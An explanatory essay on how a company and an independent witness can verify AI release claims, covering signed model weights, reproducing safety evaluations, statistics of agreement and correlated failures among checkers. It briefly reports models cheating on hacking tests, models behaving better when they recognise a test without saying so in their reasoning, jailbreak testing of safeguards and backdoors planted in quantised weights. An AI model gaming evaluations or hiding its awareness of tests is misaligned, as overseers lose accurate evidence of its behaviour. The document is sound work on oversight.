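SLSA lists three threats to code review that it does not address: two trusted people who collude, an author who deceives the reviewer, and a reviewer who approves without looking. It does tell projects to ensure that nobody controls several reviewing accounts. This is difficult for a volunteer project whose contributors may use pseudonyms, which SLSA allows. It should be easier for an AI company, which knows who its employees are, but an employee may still control an automated account.

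Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March 2024 after noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. By then the bad versions had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but not their main stable releases. Freund was lucky to notice, and counting on such luck would be a mistake. Still, starting from how the program behaved mattered, because every record of how it was made looked normal.

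### Signing AI models

An AI model's weights are stored in files, so a developer can hash and sign them like any other software. Doing so is arguably more important than it is for ordinary code, because an attacker can do significant harm by tampering with weights that nobody can inspect (Google, 2025).

In June 2025, OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, announced a common format for signing models, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. The signer lists the model's files, which can include settings as well as weights, with a hash for each, and signs the whole list. NVIDIA reports signing each model version in this format. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a model is often not the team that deploys it, and the signature lets the deploying team check that it received the right files.

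Such a signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show that the model is safe, and the builder may be the only signer. To be useful for release approval, the hash also has to appear in the witness's signed report, beside the compliance rate in the running example, so that the gate can refuse to deploy any model with a different hash. Otherwise, a builder could send the witness a cautious model and release another one.

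The developer also has to decide what to hash. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation), which produces new files and can change the model's behaviour. Sharif, in a 2026 draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, cites research in which attackers succeeded 88.7% of the time in planting malicious changes in quantised models that passed standard security checks. The draft proposes that developers sign the quantised weights too. The signed list should also cover the rest of the release candidate, such as filters and hidden instructions, because a company can change these without touching the weights.

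None of this helps customers who use the model over the internet and never receive its files. They have to trust the company's release gate, or an outsider who has checked it.

### Controlling access to the weights

AI companies have also adopted two-person rules for access to model weights, mainly to prevent theft. When Anthropic activated stricter safeguards in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. It also described limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy very large files unnoticed. Anthropic had earlier proposed that nobody have permanent access to critical systems, and that employees instead ask a co-worker for temporary access and give a business reason.

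Like code review, these controls can fail if the co-worker is careless or complicit. Anthropic's safety policy treated sophisticated insiders who already had access to the weights, or could request it, as outside the scope of this level of protection.

Permission to handle the weights is different from permission to release the model. A company could require two people to open the weights file and still let one executive release the model based only on the builder's assurance. It could apply the same control to releases by blocking the transfer of weights to public servers until both the witness and the signatory have signed.

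### Why a witness cannot simply retrain the model

Bitcoin Core's volunteers independently build the program from its source code and check that their results match. An independent checker usually cannot do the same for a large model, because retraining it would cost a great deal and would probably produce different weights even with the same data and code.

One reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. In a common number format, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0 because the computer rounds away the 1. Training spreads huge numbers of additions over many chips, which may not finish in the same order each time. A tiny difference early in training can grow as each update builds on the last. Developers can force a fixed order, though this often slows training, and the witness would still need the same data, software and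 type of hardware.

Even a perfect match would show only that a particular recipe produces particular weights. If someone had poisoned the training data, every faithful rerun would produce the same poisoned model, just as every faithful build of xz contained the backdoor.

The witness therefore has to reproduce claims about the model's behaviour, and two honest results will seldom be identical. One witness might find that the candidate complied with 14 of 200 harmful requests, and another, using 200 fresh requests, might count 18. Both rates, 7% and 9%, are within the 10% limit, but the hashes of the two result files would not match. A pipeline can confirm that both witnesses signed their reports and tested the same candidate, but someone still has to decide how close two results must be to count as agreement.

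## What counts as reproducing a result by a materially different method?

A materially different method checks a claim without sharing the original method's likely sources of error, so whether a method qualifies depends on what is likely to have gone wrong. If the witness runs the builder's own test program and gets the builder's answer, any fault in the program is in both results. The statement "the witness confirmed the result" could describe an afternoon spent with the builder's spreadsheet or a month spent writing new tests.

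### Five degrees of reproduction

The table lists five ways to check the 10% claim from the running example, starting with the least independent.

| What the witness does | An error it catches | An error it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reads the logs of the builder's test | The scoring program counted crashed runs as refusals | The builder reported its luckiest run and left out the others |
| Re-runs the builder's code on the candidate | The reported score came from a lucky run or an older version | A bug in the code, which produces the same wrong score again |
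| Re-implements the test from its written description | The bug in the builder's code | The builder tuned the candidate to these 200 requests |
| Writes new requests for the same claim | The tuning | The model refuses direct requests but gives the same help during a long task |
| Tests the claim by another kind of evidence, such as long tasks | A weakness that single requests do not expose | Both parties misread the rule on what counts as harmful |

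Re-reading the logs or re-running the code is too close to the original method for a claim that could decide a release, because the checker reuses the builder's requests and usually its definition of compliance. Re-implementing the code is materially different only if the error is likely to be in the code, so reproducing the 10% claim requires at least new requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, similarly lists confirming a developer's claims and adding methodological independence as separate uses of outside assessment.

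Less independent checks are still worth doing first, because they take little effort and can catch errors that a more ambitious check would miss. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reviewed 6,390 records of AI agents at work and found refusals and faulty use of tools, which a pass rate doesn't distinguish from a lack of ability. A model can also pass without having the ability. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. Someone who reads the log can see this cheating, which might just happen again if the test is rerun.

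Testing the same safeguards with a different kind of task can lead to the opposite conclusion. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. CAISI also gave it ten long tasks in which it had to turn a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working attack, and it never refused. The long tasks did not state a malicious purpose, so the model might have treated them as legitimate security research. But an attacker can leave out the malicious purpose too, so a signatory who saw only the results from the 30 requests would have overestimated the safeguards.

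### Keeping the two results apart

Suppose a witness knows that the builder found 6% and its own first count comes to 12%. It will probably look for a mistake, find some answers that could go either way, and recount. If its first count had been 6%, it would have stopped there. An honest witness can drift towards the builder's figure like this without noticing, so the order of the work matters:

1. The builder writes down its claim and hands over the candidate, which both parties identify by its hash.
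2. The witness writes down its method: how many requests it will use, how many attempts it will make at each, how it will score the answers, and how close the two results must be to count as agreement. It leaves a dated copy with someone outside both teams.
3. The witness runs its tests without showing them to the builder.
4. The two parties exchange results.

If the builder sees the tests early, it can train the model on them or add a filter for those requests. A promise not to do so is hard to check. OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, before it announced its own score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, only a verbal agreement barred the company from training on them. Epoch AI, the research institute that wrote the test, had kept a separate set of problems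 private.

The hash is easy to check if the witness has the model's files. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and warns that Z.ai's online service might have given different results, especially on safeguards. A witness that can only send requests to the builder's servers must trust the builder about which model is running.

The witness can still take advice from the builder. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. Taking such advice is fair when the builder claims that a model is capable, because a witness who runs the model badly would understate its capability. The 10% claim needs more suspicion, because a witness who does not know how malicious users phrase their requests will see many refusals and report that the claim holds, which helps the builder. The witness should follow the builder's instructions for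 running the model, but attack the safeguards in its own way.

### Do 6% and 12% agree?

Suppose the builder finds 12 compliant answers to its 200 requests (6%), and the witness finds 24 compliant answers to 200 new ones (12%). Only the builder's result is within the 10% limit.

Both figures are estimates from samples. For a fraction *p* of *n* answers, the formula that gave the spread of the ten variants' scores, √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), gives a standard error, or typical chance variation, of about 1.7 percentage points for the builder and 2.3 for the witness. To test whether chance could explain the gap, assume for the moment that both parties measured the same underlying rate. The best estimate of that rate is 36 out of 400, or 9%. The standard error of the difference is then

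√(0.09 × 0.91 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0286,

and the gap, measured in standard errors, is

*z* = (0.12 − 0.06) / 0.0286 ≈ 2.1.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 4% of the time. By the usual convention, a *z* beyond 1.96 counts as more than chance, so the results disagree, but only just. With 23 compliant answers instead of 24, *z* would be 1.95 and the results would count as agreeing, which is a good reason to choose the rule before anyone counts the answers.

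Taken at face value, the builder's result is fairly good evidence that the candidate meets the limit, and the witness's is weak evidence that it does not. If the true rate were exactly 10%, a sample of 200 would contain 12 or fewer compliant answers about 3% of the time, and 24 or more about 20% of the time.

Pooling the samples and approving the release at 9% would be a mistake, because pooling assumes that the two parties measured the same thing, and the *z* value casts doubt on that. Pooling would also let a builder dilute an unfavourable result by running more requests. If the builder ran 2,000 requests and still measured 6%, the pooled rate would fall to 6.5%, whatever had caused the witness's 12%.

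A rule that only requires both results to fall on the same side of the limit would count 1% and 9% as agreeing, although something has probably gone wrong, and 9.5% and 10.5% as disagreeing. A rule based only on *z* makes agreement easier to reach with small samples. With 50 requests each, 3 and 6 compliant answers give rates of 6% and 12%, but *z* is about 1.05, so the results count as agreeing. Each party would need about 350 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 6% and 12%.

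The value of *z* also depends on how it is calculated. When Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on a science test with the scores it had measured itself, it used only its own standard error and treated the developer's figure as exact. Doing the same in the 200-request example would raise *z* from 2.1 to 2.6. NIST argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. All the figures above, for example, assume that the requests are independent. If the 200 requests were 20 requests worded ten ways each, the uncertainty could be much larger.

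A reasonable rule for the 10% claim would have two parts. The gap between the builder's result and the witness's must be no larger than chance would explain, with a sample big enough to reveal a gap that matters. The witness's result must also support the claim on its own. With 200 requests and 95% confidence, the second part allows at most 12 compliant answers. This is strict, since a candidate with a true compliance rate of 6% would fail about 40% of the time. With 500 requests and the same confidence, it would fail only about 5% of the time, so a builder that is sure of its model has a reason to pay for a bigger test.

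### What could explain the gap

If the builder and the witness get different results, that alone does not show who is wrong. The two should compare how they ran the tests before anyone accuses the builder of cheating or the witness of incompetence. According to UK AISI, government institutes that ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents in 2025 started from an earlier finding that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

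The number of attempts could explain the whole gap. Suppose the model complies with any request 6% of the time, the builder asks once, and the witness asks twice and counts a request if either answer complies. The witness should then expect

1 − 0.94² ≈ 11.6%.

Real models are less random than this. They tend to comply reliably with some requests and refuse others, so a second attempt usually adds less.

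Errors by the grader, the person or program that scores the answers, could also explain most of it. If the true rate is 6% and the witness's grader mistakes 6% of refusals for compliance, the measured rate rises to about 11.6% again. A related problem is that a model can seem to comply while providing nothing useful, so CAISI measured both the share of GLM-5.2's answers that an AI grader scored as fully compliant and how much relevant detail the answers contained.

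Prompts and tools are common causes too. Anthropic reported that a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify them, because testers often do not report which prompt they used. For agents, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* singles out the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and lets it work in steps, as having a huge effect on scores.

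The two parties may also have tested different versions. UK AISI tests hacking ability on simulated computer networks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Chance could easily produce that difference with so few attempts. But the later version also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before, so it was probably more capable.

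The quickest way to find the cause is to swap one part at a time. The witness can score the builder's saved answers with its own grader. If the 6% becomes 11%, the graders differ, and the two parties can review together the answers that were scored differently. If it stays at 6%, the witness can send the builder's requests to the model with its own settings, and so on. By then the builder will have seen some of the witness's tests, so any later check needs new ones.

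### Three public disagreements

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the test set-up or the version of o3 may have differed. OpenAI's chief research officer had attributed the higher score to "aggressive" settings, which let the model do more computation on each problem. OpenAI also said it had tuned the released model for speed. Both scores may therefore have been correct, but customers could not buy the system that had scored 25%.

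Epoch AI was not fully independent of OpenAI, but it still published a figure less than half of OpenAI's. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and that it had not been open enough about the relationship.

In a 2026 case, the choice of tests mattered more than the settings. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published results that put its V4 Pro model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly. It had also committed to a set of tests in advance, so it could not drop any on which the model did well.

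On GPQA Diamond, which is public, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 60%. DeepSeek might have tuned its model to the public tests, or the model might be worse at the kind of work PortBench involves. CAISI's results don't show which explanation is right, but they show that re-running DeepSeek's chosen tests would have confirmed its scores and missed the weakness.

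Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 had a similar outcome two months later. The company placed the model's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public tests, but on PortBench it measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8. The standard errors were 4.5 and 4.0 points, which makes *z* about 3.2, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

CAISI is an American agency judging Chinese rivals of American companies, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, so a second institute's results are useful. UK AISI found that on its own hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. UK AISI tested only one skill and found a slightly shorter lag than CAISI did, but its results support the same conclusion.

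### How governments test models before release

CAISI and UK AISI tested the Chinese models when the public could already download them. Both also test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the developers.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier agreements with other companies. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It can also test in classified settings. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Testing a version without safeguards can show how dangerous the model would be if they failed, but because that version is not the release candidate, it cannot show whether the candidate complies with 6% or 12% of harmful requests. In its published work CAISI tests capabilities and safeguards on different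 configurations, and uses the public one for safeguards.

UK AISI writes many of its own tests. In its shorter hacking tasks, a model has to find a secret string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Its longer simulations cover whole networks, and one of them is a 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours. Results can differ between the two kinds of test. The gap between open and closed models was larger on the long simulations, though UK AISI considers that comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than tasks. The institute says it also reads transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, so that cheating does not inflate the scores.

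These institutes rarely try to reproduce a particular number from a developer before release. They mostly run new tests to find out what the model can do. Their methods are therefore materially different, but a signatory may not be able to compare the findings directly with the builder's claim.

A June 2026 executive order added a US process in which developers can volunteer models for classified tests of hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the White House shared the testing framework with selected companies but said it would not publish it. Keeping the test questions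 secret makes sense, but with the whole framework secret, the public cannot tell which of the five degrees of reproduction it involves, if any.

### Limits

The first obstacle is access, because an outside tester with no legal right to test a model needs permission. UK AISI could not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October, Britain's AI minister announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about whether its access would be permanent (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test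 latest AI models, minister says*).

Outside evaluators with access to a model often have little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and cut back its assessment. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that 20 business days are often necessary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Four days may be enough to re-run someone else's code, but probably not to write and check a new test.

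Computing also costs money. UK AISI found that agents' success rates on seven tests rose by up to 25% when they could use more computation, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. A witness on a small budget may therefore report that a model cannot do something dangerous when a well-funded attacker could make it do so. UK AISI has released a tool that saves money by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough. A witness that uses such a tool should fix the stopping rule in advance, or it could stop when its result happens to match the builder's.

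Secret test items protect against tuning and keep dangerous material out of circulation, but fewer people can check them for mistakes. According to Epoch AI, the first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% across its three easier tiers and 40% in the hardest. Two parties that use the same faulty items can agree closely and both be wrong. A witness can let a third party inspect its items. It can also publish a hash of them before the test to prove later that it did not change them.

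Models that recognise a test are a harder problem. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes models that can tell tests from real use and sometimes adjust their answers to look less capable or better behaved. If the candidate behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the builder and the witness may both measure 6% while real users get 12%. Their figures could also differ if only the builder's requests look like a test. The witness's higher figure would then be the better guide to behaviour after release.

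Reading the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion helps only if the suspicion appears there. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Mythos has behaved as if it knew it was in a test without mentioning this in its reasoning. A witness can make its tests more realistic, for example by copying the format of real users' requests, but it cannot be sure the model was fooled. Records of real use would be better evidence, but a new candidate has none until after the signatory has decided.

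## How much does a second check add if both can fail together?

Suppose the builder's check misses 10% of the harmful replies a model gives, and the witness's check also misses 10%. If the checks fail independently, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of harmful replies get past both. If both tend to miss the same replies, that figure can rise as high as 10%, in which case the second check adds nothing because it misses every harmful reply that the first one missed.

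### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when some proposed N-version programming. Several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

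The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million test cases.

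The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

To see how many joint failures independence would predict, let *pᵢ* be the failure rate of program *i*. The chance that no program fails on a given input is

*P₀* = (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *p₂₇*),

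and the chance that exactly one fails, *P₁*, is the sum of *P₀* × *pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*) over all the programs. Two or more therefore fail with probability 1 − *P₀* − *P₁*. With the measured failure rates, that comes to about 126 inputs in a million, a tenth of what happened. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle they form can be 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson considered the specification clear and blamed these mistakes on gaps in the students' understanding of numerical methods and geometry. When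 they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Extra versions still lowered the average failure rate, from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 across all the groups of three that the researchers could form. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

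### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment, arguing that students had written small programs by a casual process and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own later experiment, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

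In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures were independent. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't settle the question. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent. Its developers had used a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics had taken part.

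The reply settles the narrow question. On the wider one, Knight and Leveson had already conceded the critics' point that the programs were only a few hundred lines long and the result might not extend to other applications. An experienced professional's program shared failures with one by a student who had never programmed for a living, but that is a single case.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised another objection that is more relevant to release decisions. He argued that a multi-version system gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors at the same time, because otherwise they disagree and someone notices. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has still failed to do its job. That is a good answer for software that must keep an aircraft flying, but some systems can safely stop. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals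 around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed.

A release is more like the railway, because the signatory can postpone it while the builder and the witness work out why they disagree. The danger is that both wrongly report a pass. When the only possible verdicts are pass and fail, two wrong verdicts always match, so no disagreement alerts anyone.

### Why separate work still fails together

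The students worked separately, but their failures were related because some inputs are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) turned this into a model that applies equally well to checks.

Imagine every check that competent people might produce with a certain method. Let θ(*x*) be the fraction of those checks that would miss a problem in case *x*. This is the difficulty of the case. Pick two checks at random, without letting either influence the other. On case *x*, both miss with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), or θ(*x*)². Nobody knows in advance which case will come up, so we average over the cases:

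P(both miss) = E[θ²].

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both miss) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The chance that both checks fail is the sum of two terms. The first is the chance if the checks failed independently. The second comes from differences in difficulty between cases. It is zero only if all cases are equally difficult, and otherwise it raises the chance that both checks fail. Keeping the two teams apart does not remove it.

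Suppose half of a model's harmful replies are easy to recognise, and a check misses 1% of them. The other half are hard, perhaps because the model gives partial help in the middle of a long answer, and the check misses 19% of those. The table also includes a different method, for which the first half is hard and the second half is easy.

| Replies | One check misses | Two checks of the same kind both miss | Two checks with opposite weak spots both miss |
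|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the first check | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |
| Hard for the first check | 0.19 | 0.0361 | 0.0019 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.0181 | 0.0019 |

If the two checks failed independently, the chance that both miss a harmful reply would be 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010. Adding the variance of difficulty, 0.09² = 0.0081, gives 0.0181 for two checks of the same kind. Out of 10,000 harmful replies, 181 get past both checks instead of 100.

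Of the replies the first check misses, 95% come from the hard half. The second check therefore misses 18.1% of them, although it misses only 10% of replies overall. If a third check of the same kind is added, about 0.34% of replies get past all three, compared with 0.1% if the checks were independent. Nearly all the remaining replies are hard, and each further check still misses almost a fifth of them.

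Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many more versions of a program a voting system could need when the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. They assumed an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and a plausible spread of difficulty, in which 10% of programmers would get the hardest inputs wrong. Five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion if the programs failed independently, but under their model it took seventeen. They had to choose the spread themselves because nobody had measured one, so the comparison illustrates how large the effect could be but isn't an estimate for any real system.

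They also found that extra versions can make a voting system worse. If more than half of programmers would get an input wrong, adding versions makes it more likely that the wrong answer wins the vote. A release rule that lets any single check block the candidate avoids this problem, because adding a check can never let more bad candidates through, though it can block more good ones.

The model assumes that the checks have nothing in common beyond the difficulty of the cases. If the witness uses the builder's scoring program, or sees its verdicts first, the joint miss rate can be higher than in the model.

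### Choosing a check with different weak spots

The last column of the table comes from a generalisation by Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They let the two parties use different methods, *A* and *B*, each with its own difficulty function. On a given case, both miss with probability θ*A*(*x*) × θ*B*(*x*). Averaging over the cases gives

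P(both miss) = E[θ*A*] × E[θ*B*] + Cov(θ*A*, θ*B*).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same cases, and negative if one tends to catch what the other misses. In the example it is −0.0081, so the joint miss rate is 0.0019 rather than the 0.010 expected if the misses were independent. One check of each kind lets through fewer harmful replies than three checks of the same kind.

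This is close to a best case. Littlewood and colleagues warned in their 2001 review that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real multi-version system. Littlewood and Miller estimated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data.

The prospects seem better for checks than for programs, because people can choose checking methods that work in very different ways. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses data from an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters planted eight faults in each of two simulated programs. They trained some students to find faults by reading the code and others by running tests, and used the results of 27 readers and 36 testers. In the second program, 94% of the testers missed one fault, compared with only 15% of the readers. For another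 fault, the figures were 28% of the testers and 81% of the readers.

From these miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that different pairs of people would leave behind.

| Program | Two readers | Two testers | One reader and one tester | One of each, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Second | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

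Pairing a reader with a tester worked best on both programs, even though testers did worse than readers on average. In the second program the covariance was negative, so the mixed pair did better than independence would predict. In the first it was slightly positive, but a tester was still a better partner for a reader than another reader was. It is therefore more useful to compare a second check with whatever else the same money could buy than with the prediction from independence. The study used only sixteen planted faults and student participants, which is too little evidence to expect the same percentages elsewhere.

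A different method can also be too weak to be worth using. Suppose that a new check *B* misses 60% of the replies that are easy for *A* and 20% of those that are hard for it. The covariance is −0.018, so the two methods do have different weak spots. But the joint miss rate is

0.5 × (0.01 × 0.60) + 0.5 × (0.19 × 0.20) = 0.022,

which is worse than the 0.0181 from running a second check of kind *A*. Littlewood and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if two checks of kind *A* would do as well as two of kind *B*. In that case, one of each is at least as good as either pair. A company could get close to this condition by giving the weaker method more time or more test cases until the two perform about equally well.

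Keeping the teams apart can also make it harder to catch mistakes in the requirements they share. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because that would have required limits on communication between software and system engineers. Boeing relied on that communication to catch requirements mistakes, which could have misled every team at once. A company that separates its builder from its witness needs another way for either of them to question what the rule means, such as a written query whose answer goes to both.

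### Two lines of argument in a safety case

The same reasoning applies when the second check is a whole argument. A safety case may support one claim with two separate lines of evidence, or "legs". For a reactor's shutdown software, one leg might be statistical testing, where about 4,600 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the software fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. The other leg might be a mathematical analysis of the code.

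*Multi-legged arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) examines how much confidence a second line of argument should add. Each line rests on assumptions that may be false. For example, testing assumes that the tests resemble real use, and analysis assumes that the specification is correct. The doubt that remains after both lines depends on how likely they are to be wrong together.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the claim must be true if either line is sound, and that each line has a 10% chance of being unsound. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. Now suppose that both lines rely on one reading of what counts as a harmful request, and that this reading has a 4% chance of being wrong. Each line also has a 6.25% chance of some unrelated flaw of its own, so each is still unsound 10% of the time. The chance that both are unsound is now

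0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625² ≈ 0.044.

The second line cuts the doubt from 10% to 4.4%, which is useful but a much smaller reduction than we calculated by assuming independence. Removing every other flaw from the second line would only lower the figure to 4%. Going back to the original rule and reducing the chance of a misreading to 1% would instead lower it to about 1.4%.

A second line of evidence therefore adds little when the main doubt about the first is an assumption they share. In the running example, the 200 single requests and the set of long tasks both rely on the assumption that the model will not recognise a test and behave better in it, even though the methods look very different. Records of how a closely related model behaved after release would depend instead on the two models being alike. Whoever writes the safety case can find shared assumptions by listing those behind each line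 and looking for repeats.

Testing can't always show that two safeguards are independent. If two programs each fail once in a thousand demands, independence implies that they fail together once in a million. Confirming that rate with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 million demands without a joint failure. Life-critical systems often have far stricter targets. For these systems, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments could not justify assuming independence, and that the subjective arguments for it were too weak to replace experiments. When checks have a 10% miss rate, joint failures are much easier to measure, so an AI company has less excuse for assuming independence.

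### Do language models share their errors?

Cost was once a major obstacle to N-version programming, since N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. Language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Language models also make extra checkers cheap. But these models learn from much of the same public text, and developers often train them in similar ways, so there is good reason to suspect that they tend to fail on the same tasks.

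Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

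That last result is a reason to doubt that using the best model from a second company makes a check independent. But some of the correlation may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same error, and better models will give that answer more often.

Accuracy creates another difficulty in measuring similarity, because two good models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA. In simplified form, it is

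(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two models of that accuracy would reach if their errors were independent. Take two models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. They should both be right 81% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88% of questions, the score is about 0.36. A score of zero would mean no more similarity than their accuracy explains. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, instead of only its final choice.

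Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to the judges' own. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as models became more capable. This favouritism could matter a great deal in a release decision, because a judge that resembles the candidate may approve answers that a different judge would question.

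Both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and mostly measured answers to set questions. Finding faults in a release candidate is a different task with less evidence, though Sion and April found in 2026 that a verifier from another provider did not improve detection. A model's provider is at best a rough guide to whether it will catch what another model misses.

A company can measure this for its own checkers using the method from the railway experiment. Suppose it collects 200 replies that human experts agree are harmful and gives them to two AI checkers separately. Each checker misses 20. If their misses were independent, both should miss about two of the same replies. If both miss 12 of the same replies, the second checker catches only 8 of the 20 that got past the first.

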